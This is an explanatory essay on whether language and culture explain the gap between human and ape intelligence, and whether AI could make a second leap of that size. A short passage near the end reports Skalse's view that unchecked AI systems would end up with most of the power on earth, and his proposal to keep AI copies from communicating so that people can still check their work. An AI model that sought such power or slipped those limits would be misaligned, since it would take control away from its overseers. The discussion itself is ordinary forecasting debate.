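In training, a language model predicts what comes next in a text and is adjusted to make the real continuation more probable. Knowing which words often occur together is enough to predict "morning" after "good", but knowing what heat does to eggs helps in predicting how a recipe continues after the eggs go into a hot pan. Lupyan and colleagues argue that a powerful enough learner will therefore learn much about the world that people write about, including causes and effects that seemed impossible to learn from text alone.

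In their view, a learner can get so much from text because earlier generations have already invented the abstractions it contains. Every vocabulary holds thousands of them, and like number words, they are far easier to learn than to invent. A learner that picks up the words also gets the categories behind them, and can combine these in new ways. Human intelligence would then depend less on the power of individual brains than on this shared store of abstractions, which both people and machines can use.

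Language models also learn some abilities that many researchers thought were necessary for learning language. Anyone who understands "Mary loves John" can understand "John loves Mary", but a network has little of this consistency before it learns from text. The same kind of network can learn to recognise images, so its design isn't specific to grammar. This is evidence against the idea that only a mind with an inborn grammar can learn a language, though children need far fewer words.

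Text can teach a good deal even about how things look. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare a language model with a person born blind, who learns from language what animals look like. Such a person mostly agrees with sighted people about how animals look, but differs on colour.

### What do networks learn without language?

Lupyan and colleagues say the most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, using tasks that need no words. They predict that networks trained without language could match the intelligence of other animals but would struggle with analogies, understanding other minds and learning many skills unrelated to survival.

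In a small experiment, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026, *Nothing from Something*) taught two networks of the same size to do sums with single digits, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. One network had first learned to predict English text with arithmetic and mathematical symbols removed, while the other had no prior training. None of the 10,000 practice sums used zero as a number, though it could be the last digit of an answer such as 10. The researchers then tested both networks on sums such as 2 + 6 + 0.

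Neither network learned to handle zero this way, although leaving out other digits did not cause the same problem. Both improved after training on examples of zero, and the network already trained on English needed about half as many examples as the other to reach the same accuracy. People also found zero difficult, taking about 2,400 years to get from a Babylonian placeholder to the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta's definition of zero as a number in 628.

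Training on English text clearly helped the network, but Zeng and colleagues compared it only with no earlier training. Training the network to predict music or films might have helped too. Number words also remained in the English text, and they are the kind of ready-made abstraction that Lupyan and colleagues have in mind.

*More Than Seeing* (2026) varied the images instead of the language. On 15 text-based tests, including mathematics and coding, networks trained with images scored about the same overall as matched networks trained without them. Sight therefore seems to add little to what a network can learn from text, at least when the tests are also in words.

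Some abilities need no language. *TACIT* (2026) describes a network that learned to solve mazes from pictures of mazes paired with pictures of their solutions. Xie and Alanwar report that networks can now learn to represent images as well without language as with it. These results fit the prediction, since animals also find their way around and recognise objects without words. But the experiments didn't test the other half of the prediction, about analogies and other minds.

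### Is language only a thin layer?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on trial-and-error learning, thinks people give language too much credit. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language is "just a small veneer on the surface" and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

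Sutton points out that infants wave their hands, move their eyes and see what happens, without anyone showing them which movements to make, and that squirrels learn all about their world without going to school. A language model, by contrast, learns what a person would say, and Sutton doubts that this gives it any real ability to predict what will happen.

Patel replied that no animal can go to the moon, and described Henrich's argument that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic. Sutton accepted the argument but called such cultural learning "a small thing on top" of trial and error.

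Sutton and Patel were partly answering different questions. Sutton wants to know what most of intelligence consists of, while Patel wants to know what separates people from squirrels. Language could be a small part of intelligence and still account for the whole difference. If a human mind is nearly a squirrel's mind with language added, then language explains most of the human advantage, which is close to what Skalse believes.

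Sutton's view also fits Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. As Ma explains in *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs*, machines need relatively little computation for high-level reasoning but a great deal for basic perception and movement. A common explanation is that human perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while the ability to do algebra has had very little time to evolve. People therefore notice the effort of algebra but not the much greater processing needed to pick up a cup.

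### Why can models prove theorems but not load a washing machine?

In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contrasts such successes with models' mistakes on questions that most people find easy. One question shows mugs of coffee and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

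The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the 544 questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

The test exaggerates how often models make such mistakes, because the researchers built it from questions that at least one model had got wrong. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) found similar weaknesses. In each of three runs, eight models all failed 16% of its 2,876 questions about images, and 62% of the questions that required counting.

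Language models can use number words and do advanced mathematics, but they can't reliably count the objects in a picture. The Nicaraguan homesigners had the opposite problem, since they could see the objects but lacked number words.

They do well on some visual tasks, though. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94% of questions such as which object was closer, while people got 87% right. On questions that depended on a distance in centimetres, it got 86% right and people 71%. However, people and models answered different sets of questions, and people did better than all the off-the-shelf models on simulated scenes.

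Handling objects is harder still. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. Every model could walk the robot to its goal, and most could usually play a tune on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher, and none left any laundry in the washing machine. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, when the models got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers around it.

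Macphail's warning about contextual variables also applies to language models, which may fail because of their controls. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a separately trained controller. Laurente-Ticong describes another experiment in which new control software raised Astra's success at standing bottles upright from 5 of 10 attempts to 10 of 10, with no change to the model. Performance also depends on the body. *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, describes a test in which the best model completed 5 of 16 whole jobs when it controlled free-floating grippers, but none of the nine models completed any with a full robot body.

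Better controls probably wouldn't remove the whole difference, because specialised robot models have the opposite strengths. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that GPT-6 Astra did very well at tasks such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements such as putting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models were better at precision but couldn't cope when the meaning of a task changed. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that robots learned to insert keys and spread peanut butter by having a person steer them through each task hundreds of times and training a model on the recordings.

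The models' abilities may be uneven because they learn mostly from text, which makes them best at what text contains. People have written down a great many proofs but hardly anything about how hard to squeeze a plate, because nobody needs to read it. This supports Lupyan and colleagues' view that text can teach a great deal, and Sutton's view that intelligence includes much that people never put into words.

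*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) goes further than Sutton and suggests that general intelligence requires a body, partly because the only examples everyone agrees on have one. The recent proofs show that a system can do advanced mathematics without a body of its own, although people with bodies wrote the text it learned from.

### How much of the success is due to language?

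Language models get far more language than any person does. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a person takes in 30 million to 400 million words by age 20, while a large model trains on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as many. Patel speaks of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Children have much more than words to learn from, however. People read about four words a second and take in roughly 40 bits a second, or ten bits per word. Even 400 million words, about 20 years' worth, come to only about 4 billion bits. By a rough estimate, one eye sends the brain about 10 million bits every second, so it would send that much in about seven minutes. Much of what the eye sends is repetitive, but this extra data may help explain why children need so few words. An inborn gift for language or a generally better way of learning could also explain it. The success of language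 models doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

Text is not enough without a capable learner. Lupyan and colleagues say that both the network and the collection of text have to be large enough. In *More Than Seeing*, larger networks did substantially better whether or not they had images. The network in Zeng's experiment was tiny by current standards. It was trained on about 48 billion tokens, counting repeats, which is dozens of times more than even the upper estimate for a 20-year-old, but it could not extend its arithmetic to zero without new examples.

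Pothos and Widdows add that artificial systems exceed people in nearly every aspect of processing, including speed and memory. The success of language models therefore supports both the language account and the capacity account. It can't show how far an ape would get with human language, because large models don't share an ape's modest capacity.

Today's models train on images as well as text, and they also learn by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. Zeng and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in mathematics to this trial-and-error training and to better data. Patel describes the view that learning from text makes such training possible, because a model has to get some answers right before there is anything to reward.

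Suppose a solution takes ten steps, with 50 options at each step. A network that guesses at random will find the solution about once in 100 quadrillion attempts. If training on text has raised its chance of choosing the right option at each step to one half, it will succeed about once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough to learn from. Sutton doesn't dispute that human knowledge can give a machine a start, but he expects systems that learn from their own experience to do better in the end.

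Text also records centuries of discoveries, so a model trained on it learns the results of cumulative culture along with grammar and vocabulary. Researchers could try to separate the effects of language and culture by training a large network on a great deal of everyday conversation, with no science or mathematics, and then testing it on unfamiliar problems. If it did nearly as well as a network also trained on science and mathematics, language itself would explain most of what these models can do. If it did much worse, the culture account would explain more of their ability.

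## Could there be a second advance of the same size?

Even if language and culture explain most of the gap between people and apes, machines might still surpass people by a similar margin. Skalse suspects they won't, because he thinks language is an advantage that can be gained only once. Vinding makes a fuller case for the same conclusion.

### What would make the first advance unrepeatable?

Vinding describes two changes as steps from zero to one. The first is symbolic language, which gave people theories of the world that no chimpanzee has. Astronomers can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a more intelligent mind could improve those predictions only slightly. Biologists could discover evolution by natural selection only once. The second change is cumulative technology, which took people from having no external memory to having books and hard disks, and from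 using only the energy in their food to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. Later minds can add to this technology, but they can't repeat the step from having none.

However, anything can go from absent to present only once, so we can't infer how valuable the next new thing might be from the fact that an earlier change was "zero to one". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). For example, the steam engine could be invented only once, but that was no reason to expect inventions to stop.

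Vinding also says that both changes happened over thousands of years, mostly after modern humans had evolved. A process that includes writing, printing and telescopes looks more like a series of advances than one step. Yudkowsky asks why printing and the industrial revolution seem to have brought larger gains than speech or writing, if all that mattered was being able to accumulate knowledge at all.

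The biologist John Maynard Smith counted language as the most recent of eight major transitions in the history of life, each of which changed how living things store and pass on information. Earlier ones include the move from RNA to DNA and the origin of sexual reproduction. In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), Miles argues that natural selection stopped raising intelligence once language let people form large groups held together by culture, and concludes that no species anywhere will evolve to be more intelligent than people. Even if that is right, it limits only evolution, because engineers can keep improving machines without natural selection. Maynard Smith's list is also a problem for Vinding, because seven such transitions came before language and more could follow it.

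### Can people already understand any possible mind?

Vinding also argues that people could understand a more intelligent machine much better than chimpanzees understand people, and quotes two writers who agree. The economist Robin Hanson thinks goldfish fail to understand people because they seem to have no abstract understanding. People have it, along with sciences such as economics and neuroscience that apply to many kinds of mind. The writer Ramez Naam gives the example of a computer built around a star. People can already calculate how much computing it could do before the star died, and they know that the speed of light would delay its messages to other stars.

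But we can know the general limits on a mind without being able to follow its reasoning. Someone may know how fast a chess program runs, and that it is designed to win, without knowing why it moved a particular pawn.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) makes a stronger claim, known as universality, that people can understand anything any mind can, given enough time and memory. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can do whatever any other computer can. He considers the brain such a computer, so he thinks an AI could exceed it only in speed and memory, and that people could use the same technology to catch up.

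In *David Deutsch*, Patel asked the physicist to defend this view. Deutsch discussed the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that extraterrestrials might understand things that people can't, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch replied that any special part of a brain that made this possible would have to be a kind of computer, so people could build a device that sent the same signals and connect it to their own brains.

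Yudkowsky thinks this kind of argument proves too little. Someone who can't learn linear algebra could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, given endless time and paper. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person writing out the steps wouldn't. An immortal mouse would also count as universal in this sense. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* includes a similar objection: a person with an infinite notebook could work out an enormous number without being able to understand it.

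Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if somebody rewired its neurons. Being a universal computer therefore can't be what separates people from apes. Deutsch must also claim that people have a program for creating explanations and that any such program can eventually reach every explanation. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the theory of computation.

Patel also pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey, and asked whether they could learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch thinks all of them could, except those with brain damage, if they wanted to learn the culture the subject belongs to. Patel replied that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQ scores, which would be odd if culture explained the differences between people. Deutsch suggested that the similarity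 might come from some unknown feature of how adults treat the twins. Neither had evidence that could settle the matter.

### Would understanding come in time to be useful?

Yudkowsky estimates that a computer processor from 2013 could carry out about 100 trillion steps in a day, one after another. A person doing one step a second without a break would need about three million years to repeat them. Anything that would take a person three million years to understand is, in practice, beyond human understanding.

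Speed could also change how much a mind achieves in a human lifetime. Yudkowsky thinks physics would allow a mind to think a million times faster than a person does. A mind that fast would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and in 21 hours it could do as much thinking as a person could in the time between Socrates' birth and Alan Turing's death.

A forum essay, *Are Human Brains Universal*, accepts that AI could have such advantages but doubts that they would amount to a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people. Chimpanzees will never launch a rocket, however long they have. The essay finds no comparably useful task that AI could do but human civilisation could not, even if people had until the end of the universe and never built human-level AI. On this view, an AI could be far more efficient than people without being able to solve new kinds of problem.

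The essay also allows that a larger working memory might let an AI use ideas too complex to fit in a human head. If more capacity once made new kinds of thought possible, as the capacity account claims, it might do so again.

People could use computers to overcome these limits, as Deutsch suggests, but then only the computer may understand the result. One reader of the essay pointed out that sometimes the only good reason anyone can give for why one move in the board game Go is better than another is that the program AlphaGo rates it higher. Adding speed and memory directly to the brain would avoid this problem, but nobody knows how to do it.

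### How much room is there above the best people?

In a popular picture of intelligence, all people are close together on a long scale, with vast room above them. Vinding tests this picture with chess Elo ratings, which are based on players' results against each other.

| Level | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Early beginner | About 300 |
| Expert | 2,000–2,199 |
| Highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen | 2,882 |
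| Estimate for the best possible player | About 3,600 |

A chess champion is rated about 2,500 points above a beginner but only about 700 points below perfect play. Vinding adds that computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997, even though their computing power grew a millionfold.

But an Elo difference only predicts results and doesn't measure how much better one player understands the game. If one player's rating is *D* points higher, that player's average score per game should be 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an average of 0.76, and a lead of 700 gives 0.98.

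The number of points between two players also depends on what counts as a game. If one player wins 60% of games against another and there are no draws, the gap is about 70 points. If a match of nine games counted as one game instead, the better player would win 73% of the matches and the gap would be about 176 points, although the players' abilities would be the same.

Draws make gaps smaller at the top of the scale. The table shows what happens if the better player never loses.

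| Games won | Games drawn | Average score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.55 | 35 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 191 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.95 | 512 |
| 97% | 3% | 0.985 | 727 |

Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. A strong player can therefore often draw against a perfect one by avoiding serious mistakes, without seeing most of what the other player sees. Organisers of computer chess tournaments start games from unbalanced positions because the best programs would otherwise draw nearly every game.

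The estimate of 3,600 for perfect play also looks doubtful. By 2025, the Computer Chess Rating Lists rated the program Stockfish at about that level, and new versions were still beating old ones. However, these ratings come from games between programs, so they are not directly comparable with people's.

Go shows more clearly than chess how far play can exceed the human level, because draws are rare. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Chess supports Vinding's claim that human ability covers a wide range, but it is poor evidence that little improvement is possible beyond the best human players.

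Board games may also differ from science, where nobody knows what the best possible research would look like. As an example of how much human researchers miss, a reader of Skalse's post cited ReLU, a simple component for neural networks. A paper in *Nature* described its benefits in 2000, but AI researchers ignored it for about a decade before rediscovering it. By 2015 it had become dominant.

Skalse agrees that people fall far short of making the best use of the information they have. But finding the simplest explanation for a lot of data can take impossibly long, even for a perfect program, so he expects that a very advanced AI would also miss things that look obvious afterwards. This is a fair answer about the theoretical limit, but the ReLU case still suggests that an AI could improve on human researchers just by reading and testing more old papers.

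### Could machines share knowledge much better than people?

Even if no ability as new as language remains to be gained, machines might pass on knowledge much better than people do through language. One reader told Skalse that speech is a slow and unreliable way to pass on knowledge. It is very hard to train a student to match an exceptional expert, but anyone who has an AI system's files can copy everything it has learned.

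Suppose a system stores what it has learned as a trillion eight-bit numbers. A connection that carries ten billion bits a second could copy them in about 13 minutes. A person who reads at 40 bits a second would need more than 6,000 years to take in as many bits. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of copying, because many of those bits may carry little useful knowledge. But a copy also keeps skills that an expert couldn't put into words.

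AI systems might also share their internal states directly. The reader expected merging two minds to be harder than copying one, but still much easier for machines than for people. Merging should be easiest between copies of the same system, since separately trained systems may store the same knowledge in different ways.

It is hard to say how much a society would gain from better sharing. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that most of the benefit comes from sharing anything at all. Suppose a society's achievement equals the number of minds in it times the fraction of their thinking that builds on each other's work, or only 1 if they share nothing.

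| Society | Achievement |
|---|---|
| 100 million minds that share nothing | 1 |
| 1,000 minds that share 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 minds that share everything | 1,000 |
| 100 million minds that share 1% | 1 million |
| 100 million minds that share everything | 100 million |

For 100 million minds, going from sharing nothing to sharing 1% multiplies their achievement by a million, while going from 1% to perfect sharing multiplies it by only another hundred. If people are like the minds that share 1%, better communication alone wouldn't produce a second advance of the same size. People have already passed the point where groups gain knowledge faster than they lose it, so perfect copying would only speed up that growth.

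But machines could have other advantages at the same time. If 100 million minds shared everything and each thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, their achievement under the formula would be a trillion, again a million times the figure for people. The formula is only an illustration, since many problems can't be divided among so many minds. Yudkowsky expects more from faster or better-designed minds than from additional ones.

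Another reader likewise told Skalse that a genius running 10,000 times faster, on 10,000 times as many processors, would in effect be a god. Skalse agrees that copying and speed are real advantages. He even says that in every plausible scenario, unchecked AI systems would end up with most of the power on earth.

Still, Skalse thinks it matters whether the power comes from these advantages or from vastly greater individual intelligence. If each system were only somewhat more intelligent than a person, people could check its work more easily. They could also prevent copies from communicating freely and still get useful work from each. Growth would depend on memory, data and computing power, which people could control.

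The first reader replied that a group of AI systems that is collectively far more intelligent than people is just as hard to oversee as a single system. Skalse accepts this if the group can interact freely for a long time. His distinction is therefore useful in practice only if people limit that interaction, but companies already run AI agents in teams.

### What might an entirely new kind of step be?

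Yudkowsky's main candidate for a second advance is a mind that can rewrite its own program to create a suitable representation for any problem it encounters. People can learn new notations and concepts, but they can't redesign their brains when they fail to understand a subject such as linear algebra. Yudkowsky also mentions minds that can expand onto new hardware indefinitely, or reason through very long chains of steps without error.

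People can imagine these steps because computers already do similar things. A change as new as language might be much harder to imagine, since an ape without language could not have listed what language would make possible. Our failure to think of such a change isn't evidence for or against its existence, because we could fail whether or not there is one to find.

*Are Human Brains Universal* argues, more optimistically, that human languages seem able to express anything, so people should at least be able to state the problems they can't solve. One reader objected that nobody could state Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers, in the Pirahã language. But the Pirahã could adopt number words, so the limit is in their vocabulary, not their minds. Still, the example shows that people can lack the words for a problem without knowing it.

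Yudkowsky accepts that humans have crossed thresholds that other animals have not, but he doubts that such a young species has already crossed all the important ones, or has gone 99% of the way past any of them. His doubt is reasonable, but it rests on a general judgment about how likely further thresholds are, because nobody has observed one.

### Does the gap between apes and people predict sudden progress in AI?

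Whether a second advance is possible is a separate question from how quickly it would come. AI might slowly go far beyond people, or quickly reach a limit slightly above them. But researchers also use the comparison with apes to argue about speed.

Yudkowsky takes the gap between human and chimpanzee intelligence as a sign that small changes to a brain can bring very large returns. He puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If size alone made the difference, he argues, people would probably have evolved much sooner, because evolution can change the size of an organ quickly. He concludes that most of the improvement must have come from changes in how the brain works.

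Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with less energy, the species could have kept its intelligence and evolved a smaller brain. Instead, brains grew as they became more efficient, so further thinking must still have been worth the energy it used. He infers that returns to intelligence did not fall sharply as human ancestors approached the modern level.

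The language account weakens this argument, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. If the moon landing depended mostly on many people sharing knowledge, we can infer less from it about what a better brain can do alone.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection, which he and Yudkowsky debated in 2021. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to make technology, do science or accumulate culture. Simple changes might therefore have greatly improved these abilities, but there was little selection pressure for such changes until late in human history. AI developers, by contrast, always select for usefulness, so Christiano expects them to find useful abilities earlier and improve them more steadily. He predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

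Yudkowsky replied that an early version of a technology can contain 95% of the necessary ideas and still have less than 10% of the effect. Chimpanzee brains are similar to human brains, for example, but chimpanzees have not made a tenth of the progress humans have made towards space travel. In his view, human intelligence shows that a small change in design can improve many abilities at once, and AI developers might come across such a change too.

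Deutsch's account of prehistory supports Christiano's premise. For hundreds of thousands of years, technology changed so slowly that people in a typical generation gained nothing from new inventions. Deutsch concludes that evolution can't have favoured inventiveness, and he thinks it favoured people who were good at preserving what their group already knew.

But Christiano's conclusion doesn't follow from this premise alone. Developers can also overlook a simple improvement for years, as they did with ReLU, and then make rapid progress when they find it. In favor of his conclusion, AI systems have had human writing to learn from since early in their development. Early humans first had to build up a store of knowledge, so their abilities may have seemed to jump when that store began to grow.

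The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a thought experiment to distinguish between two explanations for the abrupt human advance. Suppose people bred monkeys or chimpanzees for their progress in culture and technology until the animals built a civilisation. If the animals' progress was steady, the human advance was probably abrupt because evolution had been selecting for other things. If their progress was also abrupt, some abilities must be of little use until others are in place, and the same could be true of AI.

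Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a pattern like the human one, though he also thought a few thousand years of strong selection might give chimpanzees useful cultural skills. The experiment would take too long to run, because a chimpanzee generation lasts about 25 years.

### Which views do the results of 2026 support?

Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which the best human mathematicians had failed to do since 1859. The proof is strong evidence against a ceiling at the level of those mathematicians. Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 article *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Skalse's view allows for this, since he expects AI geniuses.

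The length of the proof bears on whether people can follow such a genius. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the first version appeared on 20 November. It had 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof was correct. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need about 16 years to read it. A version of 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November, which the same reader could finish in less than a month. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that computer checks confirmed the shorter version too.

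This supports Deutsch and Hanson against the idea that an advanced AI's work must be incomprehensible to people. The proof is in a language that people designed, and it was soon short enough for a person to read. But a person could read every line and still not understand why the proof works, so shortening it removed only one obstacle to understanding.

Teams of AI agents have also turned long human proofs into a form that computers can check. Axiom Math's October 2026 article *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, converted the proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The proof fills about 15,000 pages, so the team covered more than 600 pages a day. The team found errors, most of them minor. Anthropic's November 2026 article *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* reports that dozens of agents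 directed by one researcher did the same for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

These projects support the readers who told Skalse that copying and speed would be powerful advantages. They are weaker evidence of a new kind of thinking, because people had already found the proofs. The projects also needed many agents to work together, so companies that kept copies apart, as Skalse suggests, would lose some of the benefit.

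In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

The estimate supports the idea that AI can speed up its own development, which both Yudkowsky and Christiano expect. A doubling in speed before any sudden leap fits Christiano's gradual view slightly better, but it doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's, since he also expects some improvement before a leap. We also can't infer from the estimate where progress might end, because a system can approach a limit quickly or slowly.
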